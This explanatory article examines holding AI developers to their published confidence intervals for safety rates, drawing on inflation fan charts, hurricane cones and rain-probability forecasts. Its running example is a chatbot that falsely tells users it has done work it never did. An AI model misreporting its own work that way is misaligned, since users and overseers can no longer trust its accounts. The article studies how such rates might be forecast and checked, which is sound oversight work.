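# Holding AI developers accountable to their own stated confidence intervals

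## The proposal and how a stated interval is checked

Holding AI developers accountable to their own stated confidence intervals is a proposed rule for the companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models and the organisations that evaluate them. Before an outcome is known, usually before a model is released, the developer publishes a range for some quantity that matters to safety and the probability that the true figure will fall inside it. Somebody later measures the figure. If a developer's figures fall outside its ranges more often than it said they would, it faces a consequence. Central banks, weather services and commercial banks have decades of experience with published ranges and probabilities like these, but for AI the rule is still mostly an idea.

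Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that sometimes tells users it has done work it never did. The company announces an 80% probability that this will happen in 10 to 40 of every 100,000 replies. The unit and size of this rate are realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) registered forecasts per 100,000 replies for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and several of the rates measured later were between 10 and 40. Those forecasts were single numbers without ranges.

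Any rule of this kind needs a quantity, an interval, a stated confidence level, a resolution rule and a consequence. Here the quantity is the rate of false claims about work done, the interval is 10 to 40, and the stated level is 80%. The resolution rule is an advance agreement on which replies count as false claims, who grades them, whose conversations are sampled, and which weeks after release the sample covers. A stricter definition or a different grader could double the measured rate without any change in the model, and a developer that settles these matters afterwards can explain away almost any result. The consequence might range from a public record of past forecasts to a fine or a delay to the next release.

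### Three things called a confidence interval

"Confidence interval" can mean a range that describes the sampling error of a measurement, a range that should contain a future outcome or, loosely, a promise to stay under a limit. The proposal concerns ranges for future outcomes, but most of the intervals that AI developers publish today describe sampling error.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which a model earns a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool and estimates how much the score might vary from draw to draw. The typical size of that variation is the standard error. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it equals √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. In an example with invented models, one answers 65.5% of 5,000 mathematics questions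 correctly. The standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, runs from about 64% to 67%. The interval applies only to the same model and the same sort of question, not to how the model will behave among real users or how its successor will score next year.

Error bars can misstate even sampling error. Some benchmarks include several questions about the same passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this on DROP, one such reading test, tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual formula at all for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST,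 distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because it also accounts for the choice of questions. Both intervals describe how well a model does on questions of a given type and are not forecasts.

The non-profit evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. The upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times because the measurement had improved, with no change to the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the choice of tasks as the source of uncertainty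 shown in METR's published intervals, and treats the choice of curve linking task length to success as a separate source. These intervals therefore don't represent the developer's view of what the model might do in the world.

That mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience and advanced education. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such errors, explains that if two independent studies measure the same thing with equal precision, a 95% confidence interval from one has an 83% chance of containing the estimate from the other. Expecting 95% is one of the common misreadings, and it bears directly on the proposal. The chance is lower than 95% because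 the second estimate has its own sampling error, which the interval around the first does not account for.

A prediction interval does make that allowance. In *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024) imagine a laboratory that tests the blood of 100 adults in a town for some substance, finds a mean of 80 parts per million and a variance of 225, and plans to test 200 adults six months later. The sampling variance is 225/100 = 2.25 for the first mean and 225/200 = 1.125 for the second. Their sum, 3.375, gives a standard deviation of 1.84 for the difference between the means and a 95% prediction interval of 76.35 to 83.65 for the second mean. The 95% confidence interval for the town's true mean, from the same data, is narrower, at about 77 to 83.

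Even the wider range assumes that nothing in the town has changed, and an AI developer cannot make that kind of assumption. Suppose a test before release finds 20 false claims in 100,000 replies. Allowing only for chance in that test gives an 80% interval of roughly 14 to 26. Allowing also for chance in a second sample of the same size, taken after release, widens it to about 12 to 28. Widening it further to 10 to 40 requires judgement about everything else that could affect the result. Users will bring new kinds of request, the test setup may differ from the product, and the company may rewrite the model's standing instructions a week after launch. Formulas for sampling error can't provide this judgement, and the proposal would hold the developer accountable for it.

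A promise such as "no more than 40 per 100,000" sets only an upper limit and has no probability attached. A rate of 45 breaks it, even if the developer made it honestly, while a rate of 3 keeps it. Both rates fall outside the forecast of 10 to 40, and a developer that understands its model expects to miss that way one time in five. Checking stated intervals is therefore a way to test whether a developer understands its model, but somebody still has to decide what the model may do. A company that forecasts 400 to 900 false claims per 100,000 replies and then delivers 600 has forecast well but sold a bad model.

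### Counting misses

An outcome outside its stated interval is a miss. If the chatbot turns out to make false claims in 50 of every 100,000 replies, the company has missed, but that alone doesn't show whether it was careless or unlucky. Contini and colleagues make the same point about their laboratory, where a 95% prediction interval fails 5% of the time through sampling error alone. Honestly stated 80% intervals would miss one time in five.

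A regulator can check stated intervals more reliably over many forecasts than over a few. An honest forecaster who gives twenty 80% intervals should expect four misses, meaning outcomes that fall outside the interval, though luck will often make it three or six. If the misses are independent of one another, this forecaster has only about a 3% chance of eight or more, compared with about 87% for a forecaster whose "80%" intervals contain the outcome only half the time. A regulator who steps in at eight misses will therefore seldom flag honest forecasters and will usually catch badly overconfident ones. Milder overconfidence is harder to catch. A forecaster whose intervals contain the outcome 65% of the time would reach eight misses in only about 40% of cases. With only five forecasts, a regulator who steps in at three misses would wrongly flag an honest forecaster 6% of the time and would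 catch the forecaster who is right half the time in only half of cases.

The assumption of independence is questionable. A developer might publish intervals for twenty kinds of misbehaviour in a single model, and one flaw in its testing could make most of them wrong. The twenty intervals would then provide much less evidence than twenty independent trials, and it may take several releases to build a meaningful record.

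Too few misses are also informative. An honest forecaster who states 80% intervals would get through twenty forecasts without a miss only about 1% of the time, so a record with no misses over that many forecasts suggests that the intervals were wider than the forecaster's real uncertainty.

### Why width has to count

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated intervals. If 16 of 20 outcomes do, coverage is 80%. Calibration is the broader agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a method calibrated if events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p". Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. It depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known.

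A developer held accountable only for its coverage can meet the standard with intervals that tell people nothing useful. It can predict that false claims will occur in 0 to 100,000 of every 100,000 replies, a range that always contains the true number. If the regulator objects that this gives 100% coverage instead of the stated 80%, the developer can mix four such intervals with one so narrow that it will almost certainly miss, which brings coverage almost exactly to 80%.

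A calibration check can miss less blatant flaws in a forecast. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting in which the average outcome shifted from round to round. One forecaster knew the current average. A second ignored it and issued the same forecast every time, based on the long-run spread of outcomes. A third combined what it knew with a random error, and a fourth assigned each forecast at random to one of three students, each with a different fault. A standard calibration check tests whether outcomes fall equally often at every percentile of their forecast distributions. All four forecasters passed or came so close that their results were indistinguishable by eye. Yet the second forecaster's 80% intervals were about 40% wider than the first's. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasts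 should be as sharp, or narrow, as calibration allows.

### The interval score

To apply that principle a regulator needs a single number that takes in both width and misses, and the number must not tempt anyone to shade the truth. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule: under it, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting true beliefs. The interval score is a proper scoring rule for intervals. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became the journal article Gneiting and Raftery (2007), proved that it is proper and traced it back to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). In the form where lower is better, it is

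score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome lies outside the interval,

where α is one minus the stated level. If the outcome lies inside, the distance is zero and the score is just the width.

At a stated level of 80%, α is 0.2, and each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds 10 to the score. The chatbot company stated 10 to 40, and the outcome was 50, so its score is the width of 30 plus 10 × 10 for the distance, or 130. A more cautious company that had stated 5 to 60 would have a better, lower score of 55. Had the outcome been 25, the chatbot company would have scored better, with 30 to the cautious company's 55. Its score would also have been better if the outcome had been above 40 but below 42.5, just outside its interval. The interval from 0 to 100,000 scores 100,000 whatever the outcome.

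The multiplier of 2/α, which is 10 for an 80% interval, gives the company a reason to state the interval it believes. If the company raises the upper end by one, the extra width adds 1 to its score. If the outcome still lies above the interval, it is now closer to the upper end by one, which takes 10 off the score. Raising the upper end therefore lowers the expected score as long as the company believes the chance of an outcome above it is more than one in ten, and stops doing so when the chance is exactly one in ten. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. A company that wants the lowest expected score will leave a tenth of its probability above the interval and a tenth below, so that the interval contains the stated 80%.

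Gneiting and Raftery also showed how much information a count of misses can leave out. They simulated a quantity that is much harder to predict at some times than at others and compared three ways of setting 95% intervals, making 100,000 forecasts with each.

| How the forecaster sets the interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the uncertainty of the moment | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
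| Uses the same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Minimises average width for the required coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The three methods are indistinguishable on coverage. Anyone who then compared widths would pick the method in the bottom row, which would be a bad choice. That method keeps its average width down by shrinking the interval to a single point when the quantity is most unpredictable, so the misses its stated coverage allows occur when a user most needs a warning. The interval score ranks it behind the method that adjusts its intervals to the current uncertainty, because the penalty for a miss grows with its distance from the interval.

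The score is in the units of the quantity itself, so if a regulator added up scores for many misbehaviours, the common ones would dominate the total. Williams and colleagues say they care less about absolute error in their forecasts than about being wrong by a large factor. Scoring the logarithm of the rate would reflect this priority, because intervals of 10 to 40 and 100 to 400 would count as equally wide. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem guarantees that the rule stays proper under any such increasing transformation. However, a rate of zero has no logarithm, so the resolution rule would have to specify how to treat it.

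A score of 55 also means little by itself, because some quantities are easier to predict than others. A developer that forecasts a stable misbehaviour in a minor update will score better than one that forecasts a new behaviour in a new kind of model, but may be the worse forecaster. The natural remedy is to compare each score with that of a baseline forecast for the same quantity, such as "the same as last time". Weather forecasters report the improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this fraction is generally not a proper score, even when the underlying score is. For one common version, though, the gain from misstating a forecast fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

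### Appeal and obstacles

The proposal is attractive because safety claims are currently hard to prove wrong. If a company calls a risk "low" or its safeguards "robust", no later measurement can contradict it, but a measurement can publicly fall outside a range stated as "10 to 40, with 80% probability". Such a check would be useful because, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of that international report, evaluations before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour and developers often keep key information to themselves. Williams and colleagues argue that stating expected rates before release turns an evaluation into "a checkable forecast".

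The proposal might fail for several reasons. Developers could game the test. Mathematicians have proved that a forecaster can pass certain calibration tests while knowing nothing about the subject, and an AI developer also has some control over the outcome it is forecasting. Developers might also stop publishing intervals, or forecast only what is easy, if they can be penalized only for the intervals they publish. Finally, the failures people fear most may be too rare for a record of hits and misses to build up.

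## The Bank of England's inflation fan charts and open letters

In February 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show ranges with probabilities attached, and economists outside the Bank soon started checking them against the results. Since 1997 the Bank's Governor has also had to explain publicly why inflation has strayed too far from its target. The fan charts resemble the stated intervals in the proposed rule for AI developers, and the Governor's explanations resemble the consequence for missing them. But the Bank's two practices have never been linked, and the Governor must explain missing the target whatever the Bank had forecast.

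From 1993 until it introduced the fan chart, the Bank drew a single line for future inflation with a shaded area around it, extending on each side by the average size of its forecast errors over the previous ten years. Britton, Fisher and Whitley explain in *The Inflation Report projections*, the Bank's 1998 account, that inflation should have ended up in the shaded area just over half the time. Many readers mistook the edges for upper and lower limits on inflation, and small changes in the central line drew more attention than the risks around it.

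### How the Bank drew the fan

For each future quarter, the darkest band of the new chart had a 10% probability of containing inflation. Each pair of lighter bands, one above and one below, added another 10%, until the whole fan covered 90%. The Bank therefore expected inflation to fall outside the fan about one time in ten. The bands widened further into the future because inflation in two years' time is harder to forecast than inflation next quarter.

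The bands came from a "two-piece normal" distribution. It joins the left half of one normal distribution (a bell curve) with spread σ₁ to the right half of another with spread σ₂, and rescales the halves so that they meet at the peak. The peak, or mode, is the most likely value. The probability of a value above the mode is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean exceeds the mode by √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁). The 90% fan runs from 1.645σ₁ below the mode to 1.645σ₂ above it.

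Wallis (2004) tabulates the numbers behind each fan in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*. In November 1997 the year-ahead forecast had a mode of 2.19%, a mean of 2.72% and a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points. These figures imply a spread of about 0.38 points below the mode (σ₁) and 1.05 above it (σ₂), so the fan ran from roughly 1.6% to 3.9%, with 73% of the probability above the mode. Inflation turned out to be 2.53%.

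The target was 2.5% at the time, so the most likely value (the mode) was below target while the average was above it. The Bank preferred to emphasise the mode. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the official definition of monetary stability refers to average inflation, which the mode understates. A lopsided forecast needs a resolution rule for which number counts as the central forecast.

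The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which has set interest rates since 1997, used its judgement to agree on the fan's mode, overall spread and skew. For the spread, it started from the forecast errors of the previous ten years and then considered whether the future looked more or less uncertain. For the skew, staff ran an economic model on an alternative assumption and the committee decided how probable that assumption was. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but it thought spending was much more likely to exceed that amount than to fall short of it, so it skewed the fan upwards.

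### Letters for missing the target

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, explaining why and what the Bank intends to do about it. The letter carries no fine or other penalty. Since the end of 2003 the target has been 2%, so a letter is due when inflation is above 3% or below 1%. The earlier target used a different measure of inflation.

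The Bank's forecast does not affect whether the Governor must write an open letter. In May 2001 the Bank forecast inflation of about 1.9% for the quarter then under way, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Inflation turned out to be 2.26%, at the 99th percentile of the forecast distribution and well outside the fan. The Governor did not have to write a letter, because 2.26% was close to the target. If the Bank had forecast 4% and inflation had been exactly 4%, he would have had to write one. Something similar happened under Mervyn King, Governor from 2003 to 2013. The blog Pyrosoft noted that one of the Bank's quarterly reports forecast inflation above 3% for most of the rest of the year, which meant that King would have to write a series of letters.

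A fan chart implies a probability that an open letter will be due. The August 1998 chart, calculated with the two-piece formula, gave about a 21% chance that inflation a year later would be above 3.5%, the upper limit at the time. Inflation turned out to be 2.17%. Clements (2004), in *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation*, examined the calibration of such probabilities for ranges of inflation relevant to the committee's remit. An AI developer that has promised to keep some misbehaviour within a limit could likewise publish the probability that it will exceed that limit.

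New Zealand attached a much heavier penalty to its target. Under the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989, the governor agreed an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose the job for inadequate performance in meeting it. Inflation rose above the agreed range in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, stayed in post, and no government ever dismissed a governor over a missed target. Dismissal is a difficult penalty to use when much of the outcome depends on oil prices and exchange rates. The penalty also had nothing to do with forecasts, so a governor who had warned of the overshoot with a well-judged probability would have had no more protection under the Act than one who had not seen it coming.

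### The record in quiet times

*Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (Wallis, 2001) was the first paper to evaluate the fans. The forecasts for the current quarter were well calibrated, but those for a year ahead were less so because the fans widened too quickly. The 2004 paper added data up to the end of 2003 and a second forecaster, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a British research institute that had started publishing inflation probabilities in the same month as the Bank. For each forecast, Wallis calculated the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. If the stated probabilities are right, half of the outcomes should fall in the middle half of their distributions.

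| Forecast | Number scored | Stated standard deviation (percentage points) | Standard deviation of actual errors | Outcomes in the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, current quarter | 26 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.16 | 16 |
| Bank, one year ahead | 22 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 0.42 | 15 |
| National Institute, one year ahead | 7 | 0.71 to 2.00 | 0.37 | 7 |

The Bank's stated standard deviation for inflation a year ahead averaged 0.59 percentage points, about 40% more than its forecast errors justified. Of the 22 outcomes, 21 fell clearly inside the 90% fan and one fell almost exactly on its edge. An accurate 90% fan would have left about two outside.

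This is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the outcomes independent, 15 or more of the 22 outcomes would fall in the middle half about 7% of the time. But the outcomes were not independent. Year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters are affected by most of the same shocks, so an error in one tends to recur in the next. The 22 forecasts span five and a half years and provide perhaps as much evidence as five or six independent ones.

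With such a short record, a few new outcomes can change the findings on skew. In 2001 Wallis concluded that the committee had worried too much about high inflation, because four of the first 12 year-ahead outcomes had fallen in the bottom quarter of their forecast distributions and none in the top quarter. The first three outcomes of 2003 then all fell in the top quarter, and by 2004 Wallis found little evidence of a lopsided error in either direction.

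The Bank's track record took even longer to build because the Bank changed the measure of inflation it forecast. According to the Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, a 2005 staff article, the most recent fan chart whose two-year-ahead forecast could be checked was from May 2003. The committee had switched to a new measure in February 2004, so no two-year-ahead forecast of that measure could be checked yet. AI developers change their products far more often than the Bank changes its measure of inflation.

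Outsiders had trouble establishing exactly what the Bank had forecast. The Bank published an "uncertainty" figure for each fan, which researchers including Wallis took to be the standard deviation. In the summer of 2003, the Bank clarified on its website that the figure was a different parameter, equal to the standard deviation only when the fan is symmetric. The corrections were very small, but a developer facing a fine would have good reason to dispute them.

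Wallis attributes the Bank's miss in 2001 mainly to food prices, which had risen after floods and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease and were unlikely to keep rising. In November 2001 the Bank nevertheless raised the standard deviation of its current-quarter forecast from 0.17 to 0.30. Wallis suggests that this might have been a response to the miss, although the Bank gave a different reason. He judges the current-quarter fans too wide from then on. A developer penalised for misses, as the Bank was not, would be under more pressure to widen its intervals, so its scoring rule would also need to penalise width.

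### Ranges taken from past errors

The National Institute relied less on judgement than the Bank did. It centred a normal distribution on its forecast and used the standard deviation of its own errors over some earlier period, which gave very wide ranges. In autumn 2000 its 90% range for inflation at the end of 2001 ran from about −0.7% to 4.7%, while the Bank's ran from about 1.3% to 3.2%. Inflation was 1.95%, which fell within both ranges, but the Bank's narrower range has the better (lower) interval score, about 1.8 compared with the Institute's 5.5.

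The trouble arose because the Institute based most of these forecasts' ranges on errors going back to 1982, which included periods of much higher inflation. When it moved the starting date to 1994, its year-ahead standard deviation fell from 1.67 to 0.71, still well above the 0.37 that the outcomes supported.

The US Federal Reserve also bases its published ranges on past errors, using a method that the economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip developed there. They averaged the errors of several forecasters over the previous twenty years and drew a range of that size on either side of the current forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve and the future resembles the past, the range should contain the outcome about 70% of the time. Meteorologists use past errors to set the size of the hurricane cone too. Basing ranges on past errors leaves a forecaster little room to widen them for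 safety or narrow them to look precise, though someone still has to choose which years to include. It also requires a record of comparable forecasts, which an AI developer with a new kind of model may not have.

### The surge of 2021–2023

Inflation rose above 5% in 2008 and again in 2011, and King had to write repeated open letters. The surge in prices after the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a far harder test of the forecasts.

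In 2023 the Bank commissioned an independent review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) compared the Bank's central forecasts with those of other central banks using the root mean squared error, which measures typical error but gives extra weight to large ones. The Bank's error for year-ahead inflation was 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 and 4.60 between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023. A 90% fan based on the 2015–19 errors would have extended about one point on either side of the forecast. The Bank's method drew on errors going back to 2004 and so allowed for larger ones, but those years included nothing like the errors that followed.

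Other central banks also made large errors, and the Bank's were mid-range. Over the same period, the European Central Bank's figure was 4.99 and the Bank of Canada's was 3.07. The figure for the average private forecast for the UK was 4.67, and its errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's over 2015–23. A later evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large errors.

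The proposed rule needs to count misses and also compare forecasts with a baseline. A regulator who only counted misses would have seen a run of them and concluded that the Bank had become a bad forecaster. The baseline comparison alone would have shown nothing wrong, even though anyone who relied on the width of the fan would have been badly misled. The rule also needs a way to treat misses with a common cause, because a few shocks produced most of the errors in that period, at the Bank and everywhere else.

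### Forecasts that depend on the forecaster

The Bank's forecasts depended on assumptions about policy. The early fan charts assumed that interest rates would stay constant and left out any uncertainty about them. Later forecasts assumed that rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government would do what it had already announced. The committee didn't always believe these assumptions. In February 2021 it forecast high unemployment on the assumption that the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home in the pandemic, was about to end. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme, and it soon did. In November 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession that never came. Bernanke attributes much of that error to the market path, which had higher interest rates than the committee probably expected.

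When a forecast assumes a condition that then fails, the forecaster can say that the forecast was never tested. Wallis argued that outsiders could still score the year-ahead fans as ordinary forecasts, since inflation reacts slowly to interest rates, but that changes in policy would affect inflation two years ahead in ways that are hard to isolate. For AI, the equivalent would be a misbehaviour rate forecast "assuming no change to the model's standing instructions". If the instructions did change, the developer would have a weaker excuse than the Bank had over the furlough scheme, because it writes them itself. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand have dealt with the problem by publishing a forecast of the interest rate they will set and basing their economic forecasts on it. A developer could likewise allow for its own likely changes when it sets the interval.

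Another problem is that the forecaster can influence the outcome. The Bank's central forecast for two years ahead was seldom far from the target, and if inflation then drifted away, the committee could change interest rates to bring it back. Good coverage at that distance would be due partly to foresight and partly to control, and counting how often inflation fell within the forecast range cannot separate the two. This does little harm in the Bank's case, because the public wants inflation near the target and a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures it. Company managers who steer reported profits towards their own forecasts do more damage. An AI developer could also steer its results, for instance by patching a model as soon as its rate of false claims rose above the stated interval. Users would benefit from the patch, but outsiders would learn little about how well the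 developer had understood its model before release.

### Bernanke's case against the fan

Bernanke recommended that the Bank abolish the fan charts. Past forecast errors were a defensible starting point for them, but the committee's adjustments to width and skew seemed to have "little or no explicit grounding in data" and gave a false sense of precision. The committee rarely changed the width but changed the skew more often, and its judgements could carry over from one forecast to the next. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden telling reporters in November 2022 that a "historically large skew" was the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation. Most of the journalists and market participants whom Bernanke's team interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and the public paid them little attention. Sweden, Canada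 and New Zealand published no fan charts at the time of the review.

Bernanke proposed replacing the fans with a regular section on uncertainty in the Bank's quarterly report. It could include the record of the Bank's forecast errors, an analysis of the recent ones and any steps taken to correct their causes. He also wanted staff to routinely report significant errors to the committee, especially those that failed assumptions didn't explain. The Bank would then examine its mistakes more thoroughly than a count of misses requires. But it would be harder to hold to account for its view of the risks ahead, because it would describe them mostly in words, which no outcome can contradict. Readers could still build a range from the published errors, as the Federal Reserve does, but the committee would no longer have committed itself to a probability.

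The Bank could also address Bernanke's complaint that the adjustments lack grounding without abolishing the fan charts. It could publish two fans, one based only on past errors and one with the committee's judgement added, and compare their interval scores over time. If judgement made the scores worse, the committee would have good reason to stop using it. AI developers could likewise compare a purely statistical range with the one their staff believe.

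The Bank of England (2024) responded on the day the review was published and committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It agreed that the fan charts had not communicated risks effectively to the public, and promised a "state-of-the-art approach to forecast error evaluation" and a process for using the results to improve its models. It did not commit to a particular replacement for the fan charts. It said it would need to consider carefully whether published scenarios, meaning worked-out alternatives to the central forecast, could replace them on their own.

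## Hurricane cones, rain probabilities and tornado warnings

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a range for the path of each storm and sets its width by formula, which avoids the ungrounded adjustments that Bernanke criticised in the Bank of England's fan charts. Other American forecasters publish probabilities of rain and issue tornado warnings. All of them learn the outcome within days, make hundreds or thousands of forecasts a year and have no influence over the weather. AI developers would wait longer for outcomes, make fewer forecasts and have some influence over what they predict. Even with their advantages, weather forecasters have sometimes skewed their forecasts or tried to improve the wrong measure.

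### The hurricane cone

While a storm is active, the National Hurricane Center forecasts every six hours where the storm's centre will be at eight later times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. It places an imaginary circle around each forecast position, and the cone on the map is the area the circles sweep out. According to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is just large enough to contain two thirds of the Center's errors at that range over the previous five years. The stated confidence level is therefore about 67%, so the storm's centre should be outside any given circle about a third of the time.

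| Hours ahead | Atlantic radius, 2026 (nautical miles) | Change from 2025 | Eastern and central North Pacific radius, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | −1 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 0 | 37 |
| 36 | 49 | −3 | 48 |
| 48 | 62 | −5 | 56 |
| 60 | 77 | −5 | 66 |
| 72 | 95 | −5 | 78 |
| 96 | 134 | −8 | 106 |
| 120 | 200 | −13 | 138 |

The Center recalculates the radii every year. For 2026 it dropped the forecast errors from 2020 and added those from 2025, and most of the Atlantic circles shrank by 4% to 8%.

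As with the Federal Reserve's ranges, forecasters have little room to adjust the cone's width. They could get a wider cone next year only by making larger errors this year, and the Center publishes those errors. The Center has changed the formula, though. The first cones, in 2002, used the average error over the previous ten years, and the present rule dates from 2007 (National Hurricane Center, 2026). According to a page on its error statistics, the Center pools several years because storms that stay in the steady trade winds of low latitudes are easier to forecast than those that move into the westerlies further north, so a single season can be misleading.

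The drawback, as Skeptical Science points out, is that the circles are the same size whether a particular storm is easy or hard to forecast. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the Center's annual review, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, that track errors tend to be smaller for storms that are already strong. In 2025 the errors were generally low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa, all powerful hurricanes, and much larger for Imelda and Fernand. The circles are therefore probably too wide for strong storms and too narrow for weak ones, even if two thirds of all outcomes fall inside. An AI developer that relied on past errors in the same way would give the same range for a minor update as for a new kind of model.

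Ranges based on past errors also lag behind changes in forecasting skill. According to *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025), the Center's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024. The circles for that year were based on earlier, larger errors, so they probably contained more than two thirds of the outcomes. If forecasting suddenly became harder, as it did for inflation in 2021, the circles would be too small.

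Many people treat the cone's edge as a limit on where the storm can go. Robbie Berg, a meteorologist at the Center, told Skeptical Science that hurricanes moving outside the cone were "taking people by surprise". According to PreventionWeb, the two-thirds level was a compromise between a cone that was too narrow and one that was too broad. In 2026 the Center began testing an alternative with a stated level of 90%. The experimental cone uses ellipses to account for errors in a storm's speed separately from errors to the left or right of its track. PreventionWeb reports that the new cone would alert more people without covering much more territory.

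The Center says it expects the storm's centre to fall inside each ellipse 90% of the time. Whether it does depends on how the Center combines the two kinds of error. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, an ellipse that extends to the 90th percentile of each kind taken separately would contain the storm's centre only about 74% of the time, because the forecast can be off in both ways at once. The ellipse would have to be about 30% longer and wider to reach 90%. Outsiders will be able to check the 90% figure against the Center's published errors.

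Publishing no range can be worse than publishing an imperfect one. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes Nate Silver's account of a flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in April 1997. The National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet, and the town's levees could hold back 52. The service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would rise above the levees. It published only the 49-foot figure because its forecasters feared that the public would lose confidence if they admitted uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the town's homes. Silver notes that sandbags might have prevented the flood.

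### The Brier score and the wet bias

A rain forecast gives a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't, so it needs a different score from the one for intervals. The Brier score is the average of (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one.

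The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p, stating f adds (f − p)² to the expected score, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 5% expects a score of 0.0475 if they say 5% and 0.07 if they say 20%.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 of the channel's probabilities, for 42 places over 14 months in 2004–06, with official rainfall records. The average same-day probability was 23.2%, but it rained only 18.0% of the time. Most of the overestimate came from low probabilities. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained 5.5% of the time, while probabilities from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. Same-day probabilities were on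 average 8.6 percentage points too high in the warm half of the year and 2.9 points too high in the cool half.

The channel made 4,930 same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of rain. Rain should have followed about 990 of them but followed only about 270, a gap too large for chance to explain. If the forecasts had been independent and correct, there would have been a 99% chance of rain following between 18.5% and 21.5% of them. An AI developer with only twenty forecasts could hide a bias this large for years.

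The bias barely affected the channel's overall score. Its same-day Brier score was 0.095, 36% better than the 0.148 for a forecaster who always stated the average frequency of rain. Replacing every 20% forecast with the true 5.5% would have improved the score only to about 0.089. A regulator that looked only at the average score could easily have missed the bias, so it should also check calibration at each stated probability.

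Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, gave Silver a commercial reason for the bias. Viewers hardly notice the mistake when they carry an umbrella on a dry day, but they blame the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. With unbiased forecasts, Rose said, "we'd probably be in trouble". Silver calls the practice deliberate in a passage from his book reproduced by Econlib. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose on their study, suggested a technical cause instead. The channel's forecasters edited a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the numbers to fit. The software seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as roughly equivalent, since they all counted as dry. Both explanations could be true, because a crude tool may have created the bias and the company had little reason to fix it when viewers preferred the biased forecasts.

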